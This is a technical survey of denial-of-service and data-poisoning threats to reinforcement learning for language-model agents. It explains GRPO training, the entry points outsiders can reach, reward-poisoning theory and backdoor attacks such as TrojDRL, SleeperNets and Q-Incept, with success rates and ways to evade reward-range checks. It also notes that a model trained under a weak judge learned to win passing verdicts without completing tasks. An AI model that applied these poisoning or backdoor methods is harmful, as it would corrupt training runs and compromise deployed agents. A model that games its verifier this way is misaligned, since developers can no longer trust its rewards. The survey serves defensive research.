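# Denial-of-service and data-poisoning threats to reinforcement learning in interactive environments

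## How training in interactive environments works and where outsiders can reach it

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes three phases in its use on language models: from 2022 developers used it to fit answers to human preferences, from 2023 to improve reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and from 2024 to train models that browse websites, run programs and use other tools over many turns. A model learning to browse or program needs an environment, which is whatever it acts on and gets observations from during training, such as a website, a game or a code sandbox (an isolated computer where programs run without affecting other systems).

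Many environments belong to someone other than the developer. A developer can build environments or store copies of them, but may also train on a live environment, meaning a real public website or service. An adversary can exploit that dependence in two ways. Access denial stops or slows a training run by making its environments unreachable, overloaded or unresponsive. Data poisoning deliberately corrupts the observations, rewards, tasks or text from which the model learns. Judging how serious either threat is in a given case requires a threat model, which *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines as an account of who the adversary is, what they want and can access, and what the system treats as trusted. The survey uses "entry point" for a specific channel through which an attacker can reach the system.

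### Policy, reward and Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such learning is the Markov decision process. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, write it as six components:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action
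- a reward function, which attaches a number to each action in each state
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- a distribution over starting states

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

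In a language model, the network's weights define the policy. Zhang distinguishes two ways of fitting the model into the framework. When it answers a mathematics question in a single response, each token (a word or a fragment of one) is an action, and the state is the question plus the tokens so far. No outside input enters while the model writes the response. When the model works with tools, each complete response is an action, and the environment replies before the next one. The model then sees only part of the state, such as an online shop's page but not the database behind it, so the process is called partially observed. One complete attempt at a task, with every action, observation and reward, is a rollout. Rollouts with tools run from 10 turns to more than 100, usually with a single reward at the end.

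### One training step

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate a browser on live websites, and their method illustrates each stage of training. Each task consists of a starting address and an instruction. They kept about 2,200 tasks from an existing collection of 292,000 after removing near-duplicates and tasks on unstable sites.

For each task, the current policy produces a group of five rollouts. At every turn, the model receives a screenshot, the current URL and a short message about the effect of its last action, then outputs reasoning and one or more browser commands. The site responds, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished, the rollout reaches the step limit (15 early in training, 30 later) or the environment fails.

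A verifier, which can be a program, a model or a person, then turns the finished rollout into a reward. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which received the instruction, the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots, and judged whether the task had succeeded. Success earned 1, repeated malformed commands earned −1, and everything else earned 0. When the same team used a weaker judge, training rewards were higher but success on separate tests was substantially lower, because the model had learned to get passing verdicts without completing the tasks.

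The next quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than others on the same task. Yang and colleagues use a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second model to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the average of the group instead:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

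Here Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If two of five rollouts earn 1 and three earn 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. If only one succeeds, the mean falls to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.4, and that success has an advantage of +2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation increases advantages in groups where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. An attacker who falsifies one reward therefore has the most effect in a group whose rewards would otherwise have been almost uniform. If all five rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Yang and colleagues discard such groups and continue sampling until they have 48 useful ones.

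The last stage is the weight update. It raises the probability of what the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative one, and larger advantages produce stronger changes. A limit keeps each step small. Once a token's probability has risen to 1.28 times or fallen to 0.8 times its old value, pushing it further in the same direction brings no more gain. The new policy then generates the next batch. The main run repeated this cycle 90 times, and the team collected about 54,000 rollouts in training.

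Two details of the update matter for security. It reinforces only the tokens that the model produced, while text and images from the website serve as context. It also applies a single advantage to every token the model produced in a rollout. Zhang cites a coding set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout, so one number would have to grade all of that work. A wrong command at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trace their attacks on GRPO to this shared advantage. If a rollout scores well, the update reinforces everything the model wrote in it, including material unrelated to the score.

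### Why nobody can vet the data in advance

Developers who train on a fixed dataset can collect all of it before they start, inspect the files, remove what looks wrong and confirm later that nobody has changed them. A table in *DeepSeekMath* contrasts supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates questions and answers from a dataset, with GRPO, where the current policy writes the answers during training. Even so, DeepSeek's mathematical training gave outsiders little opportunity to interfere, since its roughly 144,000 questions existed beforehand and a rollout contained only the model's own text.

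On a live website, the observations are new as well. Each page depends on what the current policy clicked and what the site returns at that moment, so a site that passed inspection before the first iteration may return something else in the fiftieth. Errors can also carry forward. Sun and colleagues describe a cycle in which the learner collects data, an attacker may alter them, the learner updates its policy on the altered data, and the resulting policy collects the next batch.

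The same features hamper the attacker, who cannot plan the whole attack in advance because the future data do not exist yet. An action that earns a low reward now may lead to a much better state later, so luring the learner towards it can backfire. The attacker also seldom knows how the environment will respond to each action. Sun and colleagues therefore model an attacker who watches the learner interact with the environment and chooses changes as training proceeds, with limits on how many iterations they can tamper with and how much they can alter in each. For a fixed dataset, researchers usually describe the attacker's reach with a simpler measure, the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered.

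### Four entry points

A system is publicly exposed if outsiders can influence it during training through its websites, packages, contributed data or user feedback. The access an attacker needs varies a good deal between these channels.

Live websites and interfaces are open to the most people. A site's operator controls everything it returns and needs no access to the developer's machines. The operator can deny access by refusing or delaying requests, and can poison the training data by changing the pages. Users who can post reviews or comments can poison only the parts of the page they write. Anyone who can send enough traffic to overload the site can deny access without controlling its content. Operators can also target only the agents. Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six web agents visit purpose-built sites and could distinguish each one from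 human visitors and from the other agents. Techniques meant to disguise the agents often made them easier to detect.

Websites often block bots without intending to disrupt a training run. *WebHarbor* (2026) found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one benchmark of live websites, though this was during evaluation, not training. A single blocked site seldom stops a run, because the developer can move to others. Yang and colleagues retry failed page loads and can set the system to avoid sites that are repeatedly unreachable. They can also remove a rollout from learning when the infrastructure or the judge failed, a practice that later sections call fault quarantine. Losing a service that every rollout needs is more serious. A typical run in their experiments made 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 as judge, and a long outage of that model would have left the rollouts without rewards.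 Their judge also looks at screenshots, so a site with false content could in principle mislead both the judge and the model being trained.

Third-party packages, tasks and environments reach the training run because the developer chose to load them. Here the attacker needs the right to publish: control of an account that maintains a package, or acceptance as a contributor to a task collection. That position permits poisoning, and it permits access denial too if the publisher withdraws something the run requires. Commercial services can hand outsiders the entire environment. The setting of *Bait* (2026) is a service in which the customer supplies the environment while the provider runs the rollouts and updates the model, so a hostile customer needs only an account. Knowledge of the model's internals is unnecessary. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows what observations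 look like and which actions the environment accepts, without any sight of the weights. (The victims there learn from recorded demonstrations by a stronger model, not by reinforcement learning.)

When a developer turns clicks or ratings into rewards, user feedback is the easiest channel for outsiders to reach. Sun and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to recommend items and is rewarded when users click. An attacker might create fake clicks or keep real ones from reaching the learner. Faking clicks takes little more than one or more user accounts, while suppressing someone else's requires a position between that user and the developer. Poisoning is the main danger. An attacker could also deny access by flooding the feedback system, but the developer can usually keep training on other tasks.

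Outsiders can influence training most directly by contributing rollouts and compute. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from machines that anyone could volunteer. To limit what a hostile volunteer can do, they assign tasks by a fixed formula so that volunteers cannot pick easy ones, require cryptographic evidence that the correct model produced the text, and check that reported rewards fall within set bounds. A bounds check alone would not catch a plausible false reward, which matters because the volunteers' machines also ran the code that the model wrote. To guard against denial of service, they reject files that would crash the training program, limit requests from each address, and hide the addresses of participating machines.

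An attacker who controls a website can only change what the model sees or how the verifier scores it, and must rely on the model to produce the unwanted action. A hostile contributor to training can also write the actions. Blagoev and colleagues assume a contributor who knows the reward function, has correct solutions, and inserts unwanted text into them where it does not affect the score. In their experiments, the honest contributors' models learned the inserted text.

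### Availability poisoning, backdoors and the phrase "denial of service"

Availability poisoning aims to make the trained model worse in general. Other attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) treats backdoors as a special type of data poisoning. General damage tends to show up in ordinary tests, but a model with a successful backdoor performs normally until somebody supplies the trigger. Some attacks fall between the two and plant one specific behaviour that appears all the time, as Blagoev and colleagues did when they taught models to insert a fixed phrase into their answers.

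Researchers use "poisoning" and "denial of service" inconsistently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that "poisoning" covers both tampering with the training data alone and tampering with the training procedure itself. "Denial of service" is more confusing. Network engineers use it for making a service unavailable. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), it refers to models that produce gibberish when a trigger is present and otherwise behave like unpoisoned ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) uses the same meaning and measures success by the rise in perplexity, a gauge of how improbable a text is. Other papers use the phrase for needlessly long output. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), poisoned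 models given certain kinds of request kept generating text until they reached a limit of 16,384 tokens, and Blagoev and colleagues use "DoS" for correct answers of excessive length.

All of these result from poisoning, and none cuts a training run off from its environment. In the following sections, "access denial" refers only to attacks on a training run's ability to reach its environment. Gibberish output in response to a trigger counts as a backdoor, and a general tendency toward wasteful output counts as availability poisoning.

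### A coding agent, from task to update

*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a model to repair software. The model works in a sandbox for many rounds, editing files, running commands and installing the packages that a project depends on. The developer then scores the attempt and updates the weights.

The task might be to fix a known bug in a copy of an open-source project, with tests that a correct repair should pass. If the task comes from a public collection, its contributor chose the description, the code and perhaps the tests, and could have poisoned any of them. The model begins by reading the project's files, including comments and documentation written by strangers, and everything it reads counts as an observation.

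Next it installs packages. Unless the developer keeps local copies, the rollout depends on a public package registry. An attacker who overloads the registry, or a maintainer who withdraws a package, makes the installation fail. An attacker who controls a maintainer's account can instead supply altered code, which runs inside the sandbox.

The model edits the program and runs the tests. By this point, any altered package is part of the program being tested and can change the test output. The model may be unable to recognise the interference, since even accidental faults can look like ordinary results. When Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error into one rollout, the model mistook it for a memory problem in the task and changed its next action, and the real bug stayed hidden.

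The verifier runs the tests a final time. If it uses the same sandbox and packages, the publisher of a package can influence the reward as well as the observations. The advantage calculation runs on the developer's own machines, which outsiders cannot access directly, but it compares rollouts with each other. If a package installed in two attempts and failed to install in three, the rewards may differ because of the registry, and without fault quarantine the update will be computed as if the difference reflected skill.

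If volunteers run the sandboxes, they can directly alter the commands, the test output and the reported reward. If the developer later trains on users' ratings of the finished repairs, anyone with an account has some influence over the next version of the model.

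## What theory says an attacker can force

Researchers have studied when an outsider can change a model's behaviour by altering the rewards or observations in its training run. Most of this work covers learners far simpler than a language model. In reward poisoning, the attacker adds a positive or negative amount to each reward before the learner receives it. In environment poisoning, the attacker can alter the rewards, the transitions (the rule that determines which state follows an action) or both.

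The attacker usually wants the learner to adopt a target policy while keeping some measure of the attack as small as possible. That measure may be the largest change to any single reward, the sum of all changes, or the number of steps on which the learner departs from the target. Some results seem to conflict only because they use different measures. Backdoor attacks such as SleeperNets, which has its own proofs, have a different goal.

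### Two actions worth 1.0 and 0.6

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between action A, worth 1.0, and action B, worth 0.6, and the attacker wants it to settle on B. If the attacker can shift every reward by at most d, the strongest attack lowers A by d and raises B by d. The learner then receives 1.0 − d for A and 0.6 + d for B. B looks better only if

0.6 + d > 1.0 − d, which means d > 0.2.

Suppose action A has a true reward of 1.0 and action B has 0.6, and an attacker can change each reward by up to d. If the attacker lowers A's reward and raises B's by 0.1, the learner receives 0.9 and 0.7 and still prefers A, but if the change is 0.3, it receives 0.7 and 0.9 and switches to B. The threshold is d = 0.2, half the gap between the true rewards, because the attacker can lower one reward and raise the other at the same time.

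### Thresholds when actions have later consequences

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) derives similar limits for tasks with many steps. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the total discounted reward that follows each action in each state. The victim usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores at random. The attacker knows the environment and can read the table at every step.

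Small changes accumulate over a long task. If the attacker adds d to every reward, the discounted total rises by d + γd + γ²d + …, which equals d/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Zhang and colleagues proved that the table's entries eventually stay within d/(1 − γ) of their true values, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can therefore narrow the gap between two actions by at most 2d/(1 − γ). Let G be the smallest gap, in any state, between the best action and the next best. The learner eventually settles on the truly optimal policy if

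d < (1 − γ)G/2.

The guarantee has no deadline, so the learner may follow the attacker's wishes for a long time first.

An attack certainly works if d exceeds an upper limit, which is (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap that the attacker has to overcome. The attacker constructs a false table in which the target actions have the highest values, then calculates the rewards that would teach the learner that table. In the two-action example, future rewards do not count, so γ = 0 and both limits equal 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the upper limit is 19 times the lower one for the same gap, and neither proof covers values of d between them.

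Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with five squares in a row. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall from the leftmost square and move right from every other square. An attacker who can change each reward by less than 0.0069 cannot enforce this policy in the long run, and one who can change it by more than 0.132 can. In simulations, attacks also succeeded with changes of 0.1, so 0.132 is higher than necessary. The mathematics also implies that rewards are harder to poison when they separate good actions widely from bad ones, which offers one defence.

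### Attackers who react to the learner

In a non-adaptive attack, the change to a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attacker also uses what the learner has learned so far, which can make the attack much faster.

The five squares show why. A non-adaptive attacker cannot teach the learner anything about the leftmost square until the learner happens to visit it, and the attack teaches the learner to move right from every other square. With the 10% random exploration that Zhang and colleagues used, the learner moves left only about 5% of the time. Each extra square multiplies the expected wait for that visit by roughly 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), so the wait grows exponentially with the length of the row.

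An adaptive attacker first makes moving left look attractive, which draws the learner to the far square. Once the learner has learned the target behaviour there, the attacker teaches it the squares nearer the start. Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of steps this attack needs grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the number of states. The proof requires that the attacker cares about only a few states and can make large changes to the rewards.

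They tested this on rows of 3 to 12 squares, allowing changes of up to 2 to each reward. As the row got longer, the number of steps the learner spent off target grew exponentially under the best non-adaptive attack and linearly under the adaptive attacks. On the five-square row with changes of up to 1, their hand-designed adaptive attack left the learner off target for about 30 steps out of 100,000. Adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones when the attacker could change each reward by only 0.1, presumably because such small changes cannot steer the learner quickly.

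### Why forcing a policy can be cheap

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) removed the cap on individual changes and looked for the attack that required the smallest overall change. They proved that without a cap, reward poisoning can make any target policy optimal. Their attacker knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm, and assumes only that the learner has low regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. A "no-regret" learner's average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

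The learner's competence limits how much the attacker has to alter its rewards. In the two-action example, the attacker could leave B alone and lower A's reward from 1.0 to 0.5, making B look better by 0.1. The attacker then changes the reward by 0.5 each time the learner tries A. If the learner's regret after T steps is about √T, it can choose A at most about √T/0.1 times. Over 10,000 steps, that is 1,000 choices and a total change of 500. Over a million steps, it is 10,000 choices and a total change of 5,000, so the average change per step falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

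An attacker who lowers A's reward by 0.25 and raises B's by 0.25 also makes B look better by 0.1, but must change the reward on every step, even when the learner chooses B as the attacker wants. Over a million steps, these changes total 250,000. Lowering A alone requires less total change but larger individual changes, because A must fall by more than 0.4 to drop below 0.6. If individual changes are capped at a value between 0.2 and 0.4, the attacker can still make B look better than A, but must keep raising B's reward whenever the learner chooses it.

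Rakhsha and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with four states. When attacks altered only the rewards or transitions of non-target actions, the average attack cost fell towards zero as the learner took up the target actions. Attacks that could also alter the target actions continued to incur a cost throughout. These attacks had a lower cost only against a learner that computes its whole policy once, from an environment the attacker had already altered.

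Poisoning transitions is harder than poisoning rewards. Whenever the learner takes a non-target action, the attacker sends it towards the worst state. This works only if states differ enough in value, since sending the learner elsewhere has no effect when all states are equally valuable. The same team's longer treatment, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), found that altering rewards and transitions together can require smaller changes than altering either alone.

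### Attackers who start with no knowledge

In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who faces a series of learners, each training on the same task. The attacker knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. Their example is a seller who uses fake purchases and reviews to mislead an online shop's ranking system.

For the early learners, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin flip. Since no action earns a better reward than another, the learners try all of them, and the attacker records the results. The attacker uses these records to estimate a set of plausible environments, then chooses reward changes that would enforce the target policy in all of them. The team proved that the attack's cost can come close to that of the best attack by someone who knows the environment.

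This result greatly reduces what the attacker must know, but the attacker must still see every state and action and be able to overwrite every reward. The proof also assumes a finite set of states, each of which the learner has some chance of reaching under any policy. A developer who knows roughly what normal rewards look like might notice the coin flips.

### Environments that resist poisoning

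In the two-action example, the attacker can lower A without affecting B. When a learner cannot keep a table for every state, it estimates rewards from features that actions share, so lowering the estimate for one action can also lower the estimates for others. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when this sharing protects the learner in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of features.

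Their test looks for a false set of reward weights that meets three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy reaches, the target action beats every alternative by some margin.
- The rewards for the target actions stay as they were, so the attacker pays nothing once the learner complies.
- The weights stay within a fixed size.

Finding the largest possible margin is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that this margin is positive if and only if there is an attack that works against any no-regret learner and whose total cost grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. When they instead cap the change to each reward, they recover the upper threshold that Zhang and colleagues found in the tabular setting.

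In some environments, an attacker cannot make the target action look best. Suppose there are three actions and the target's features lie exactly halfway between those of the other two. The target's estimated reward is then always the average of the other two estimates, so no choice of weights gives it a positive margin over both.

The team then used a neural network to learn approximate linear models of three simulated control tasks: a car on a hill, a running robot and a pendulum. For each task, they collected 100 environments that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable environments and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. These classifications apply to the learned models, and repeated training runs on the same task could produce either a vulnerable or a robust model. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also caution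 that the proof may not hold for the original, non-linear task.

### What a robust learner can guarantee

Other researchers have designed algorithms that limit the damage by bounding regret, measured in true rewards, after T episodes with total corruption C. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such guarantees for multi-step tasks in which an adversary can corrupt both rewards and transitions. Its bound multiplies corruption by √T. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave a bound that adds the two instead.

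*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives a method that reaches √T + C for tasks small enough to fit in a table, without knowing C in advance. The method runs several copies of a learning algorithm, each set to tolerate a different amount of corruption. Copies set to tolerate more are safer but learn more slowly, and the method shifts between them according to how they perform.

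The table below applies these formulas to 10,000 episodes with a maximum reward of 1 per episode. It leaves out constants and the size of the task, so the numbers show only how the guarantees scale.

| Guarantee | C = 10 | C = 50 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues: (1 + C)√T + C² | 1,200 | 7,600 | none |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms*: √T + C² | 200 | 2,600 | none |
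| Wei and colleagues, tables: √T + C | 110 | 150 | 1,100 |
| Wei and colleagues, linear, fast algorithm: √((1 + C)T) | 332 | 714 | 3,164 |

"None" means the bound exceeds 10,000, the most a learner could lose. For linear processes, Wei and colleagues matched the √T + C rate only with an algorithm that is too slow to use in practice.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves that, in some environments, every algorithm suffers a loss proportional to the total corruption C, even if it knows C beforehand. In those environments, an attacker who corrupts a constant share of the training can therefore keep the average loss from shrinking to zero, however long training runs.

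The attack on the two-action learner is consistent with these guarantees because the two lines of research count corruption differently. Over 10,000 steps the attacker changed the learner's rewards by a total of 500, while the learner chose B 9,000 times and lost 0.4 each time, or 3,600 in total. The attacker's total includes only the rounds in which the learner chose A, whereas Wei and colleagues count the largest change to any action in each round, whether or not the learner takes that action. Since A's reward is 0.5 too low in every round, C is 5,000, and the bound of √T + C allows a loss of 5,100. If C were 500, the bound would allow a loss of only about 600, and the attack would violate it.

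A better algorithm would not solve this, because a learner receives exactly the same data whether A really yields a reward of 0.5 or an attacker makes it appear to. A learner that resists the attack will therefore choose wrongly when A really does yield 0.5. Protection has to come from outside the data, such as a limit on how many rewards the attacker can change or prior knowledge of which rewards are plausible.

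### Learning from rewards in the prompt

A model can also learn without changing its weights, by reading earlier attempts and their rewards in its input. This is called in-context reinforcement learning, and an attacker can poison those rewards after training has ended. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, alongside a population of attackers that tried to lower its true reward.

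In the main test, a learner chose among five options 500 times while the attacker altered the reward on 40% of steps. Sasnauskas and colleagues measured regret against an attacker trained specifically on each method:

- The transformer trained alongside attackers lost 24.2.
- The same transformer without that training lost 59.4.
- An existing algorithm designed for corrupted rewards lost 82.5.
- Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm with no such protection, lost 94.3.

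Without any attack, the protected transformer lost 13.0, against 8.7 for Thompson sampling.

The protection depended on the kind of attacker seen in training. The regret of a transformer trained only against non-adaptive attackers rose to 88.1 when the attacker could adapt to the learner's past choices. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack to 21.3. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the transformer does well partly because it has learned which rewards are plausible in this family of tasks. The two-action learner lacked this knowledge. Acquiring it required practice tasks with known best actions, which are seldom available on the open web. The team argues that the results matter for language-model agents, whose tools can feed them poisoned text, but it ran its tests on simple choice problems and small navigation tasks.

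### Applying the results to language models

Nearly all of these proofs assume the attacker can change rewards directly. People who rate a model's answers come closest to having this ability. A website operator usually lacks it because the developer's verifier assigns the reward. The operator's position more closely resembles transition poisoning. An operator who wants the model to prefer one route through a site can make every other route end in failure. The verifier correctly records these failures, and fault quarantine keeps the rollouts because no infrastructure broke. As in the theory, the operator only needs to interfere when the model takes another route, so interference becomes rarer as the model takes the preferred route more often.

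It is less realistic to assume that the attacker knows the environment. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker might know the full dynamics of a small tabular task, but could hardly know those of a large environment or a modern deep-learning system. A site operator knows its own site but has no equivalent of the Q-table to read. The speed advantage that Zhang and colleagues proved for adaptive attackers therefore does not carry over directly, although an operator can still react to what the model does on the site.

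The least realistic assumption is that the state space is small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens. A language model almost never sees the same state twice, so guarantees that depend on visiting every state many times do not apply. The numerical regret bounds, which grow with the number of states, do not apply either. The lower bound still applies to any method that claims to work in every environment, because that method must also work in the small environments where the proof shows a loss proportional to C.

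The rule about gaps also holds in a modified form. When a rollout earns only one reward, an attacker cannot accumulate small changes over many turns, so the whole rollout acts like one action in the two-action example. If the rewards are graded, GRPO makes reversing their order by a narrow margin as damaging as reversing it by a wide one. Two rollouts with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 have advantages of +1 and −1. If an attacker shifts each reward by 0.21 in the wrong direction, the rewards become 0.79 and 0.81, and the advantages become −1 and +1.

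When the verifier gives only 0 or 1, how many rewards an attacker can change matters more than how much it can change each one. Suppose approach A always succeeds and approach B succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who controls a random share s of the verdicts marks every A in that share as a failure and every B as a success. A's apparent success rate falls to 1 − s and B's rises to 0.6 + 0.4s, so B overtakes A once s exceeds about 29%. The operator of one website among hundreds controls far less than that across the whole run, but it controls every rollout on its own site. Whether a habit learned there spreads to other sites depends on how the model generalises. Proofs about tabular learners cannot settle this, because those learners do not generalise.

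The proofs about attacks that need little tampering assume a learner that explores enough to find the highest-reward actions. Under GRPO, a false reward cannot reinforce an action that never appears in a rollout. If the model takes the attacker's preferred action once in 1,000 attempts, a group of five rollouts has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. Attackers can avoid this limit if they can write rollouts themselves, as the hostile contributors in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments did.

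## Poisoning experiments on game-playing and control agents

Researchers have also attacked learners that are too complex for most of these proofs. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and the agents tested usually play Atari video games or steer simulated cars and robots. Training these agents takes little compute, so a team can poison the same task many times under different conditions. The algorithms include the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which DeepSeek's researchers derived GRPO.

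Most of these experiments plant backdoors. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is how often the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present, and the normal return, which is the total reward per episode when it is absent. A smaller group changes the agent's behaviour all the time, usually making it perform worse. The concern with backdoors is that a compromised agent will be deployed, whereas the main risk of general damage is a wasted training run.

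### Altering observations, actions and rewards

Work on backdoors in deep reinforcement learning began with *TrojDRL* (2019), which trained agents on six Atari games with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and a second estimates how good each state is. The attacker adds a small visual mark to a few training screens. On those screens, the agent earns +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. A weak attacker changes only screens and rewards, as someone supplying a tampered environment could, while a strong attacker can also overwrite the agent's actions.

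Marking 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to poison the agents. In Breakout with the mark on screen, the poisoned agents lost a life after an average of 24 to 26 states, while an unpoisoned agent lasted 723. The weak attacker was about as effective as the strong one. Without the mark, the poisoned agents lasted 621 to 660 states and the unpoisoned agent lasted 613, a difference far smaller than the variation between attempts.

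The team tried two defences from image classification. Activation clustering groups training examples by the network's internal responses, on the assumption that poisoned examples will form their own group. It failed even when the team poisoned 10% of the data. Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for a small pattern that forces a particular output. It found a pattern that a defender could arguably recognise as the trigger, but it missed a second kind of backdoor that makes the agent act at random.

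### Why a fixed reward change is not enough

TrojDRL and several later attacks give the agent the same bonus or penalty at every poisoned step. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that no fixed bonus or penalty can guarantee both success and stealth in every environment, where stealth means that the agent performs normally when the trigger is absent.

The same three researchers give a simple example of failed success in a later paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An agent can either end the episode at once and earn nothing, or continue and earn 1 on every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) in total. The attacker wants it to end the episode when it sees the trigger, and pays c for doing so and −c for continuing. The attack works only if

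c > −c + γ/(1 − γ), which means 2c > γ/(1 − γ).

The value of c must exceed 49.5 when γ = 0.99 and 499.5 when γ = 0.999. For any amount the attacker fixes in advance, there is some environment in which it is too small.

A larger c makes the second failure worse. If a fast route and a slow route lead to the same finish and the trigger can appear at any step, the slow route gives the agent more chances to collect c. The agent may then learn to take the slow route even when no trigger is in view. If the trigger appears on 0.5% of steps and c is 40, each extra step adds an average bonus of 0.2.

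SleeperNets instead calculates a separate reward for each poisoned step. After an episode finishes, the attacker adds the trigger to a few recorded observations and estimates how much reward followed each one. The attacker subtracts that estimate from the poisoned step's reward, which cancels the later consequences so that only the bonus for the chosen action counts. A correction to the previous step's reward keeps the values of normal states unchanged. Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy for the altered data obeys the trigger and otherwise performs the real task optimally. The proof assumes the trigger never occurs naturally, and actual training only approximates the best policy.

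They tested the attack on PPO agents in six environments: two Atari games, three driving tasks and simulated bitcoin trading. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all six, and the poisoned agents' normal return was at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's. A version of TrojDRL limited to the same access had a 57% success rate on Highway Merge, where a car joins a motorway. Because the attacker stops poisoning whenever success reaches 100%, the share of poisoned steps fell as low as 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task. They did not test any defence, but warned that the altered rewards can become large enough for a developer to spot.

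### Keeping rewards within the normal range

In Q\*bert, an Atari game whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from −5 to +6. A rule that flags any reward outside the normal range catches both attacks. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which weakens these attacks even if nobody suspects them. In the earlier example, clipping caps the reward for ending the episode at 1, and continuing is worth more than 1 whenever γ exceeds 0.5.

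The 2025 paper by Rathbun and colleagues gets around this limit with adversarial inception. Their attack, Q-Incept, finds moments when the agent's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the attacker's choice. If a car drove straight ahead and stayed on the road, the altered record contains the trigger, a right turn and the same good outcome. Training therefore credits the right turn, although the car never turned. To find suitable moments, the attacker trains a separate network on the agent's records.

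The team trained PPO agents in seven environments and limited every attack to rewards within the normal range. The table gives the attack success rate at the higher of the two poisoning rates they report for each.

| Environment | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
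| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

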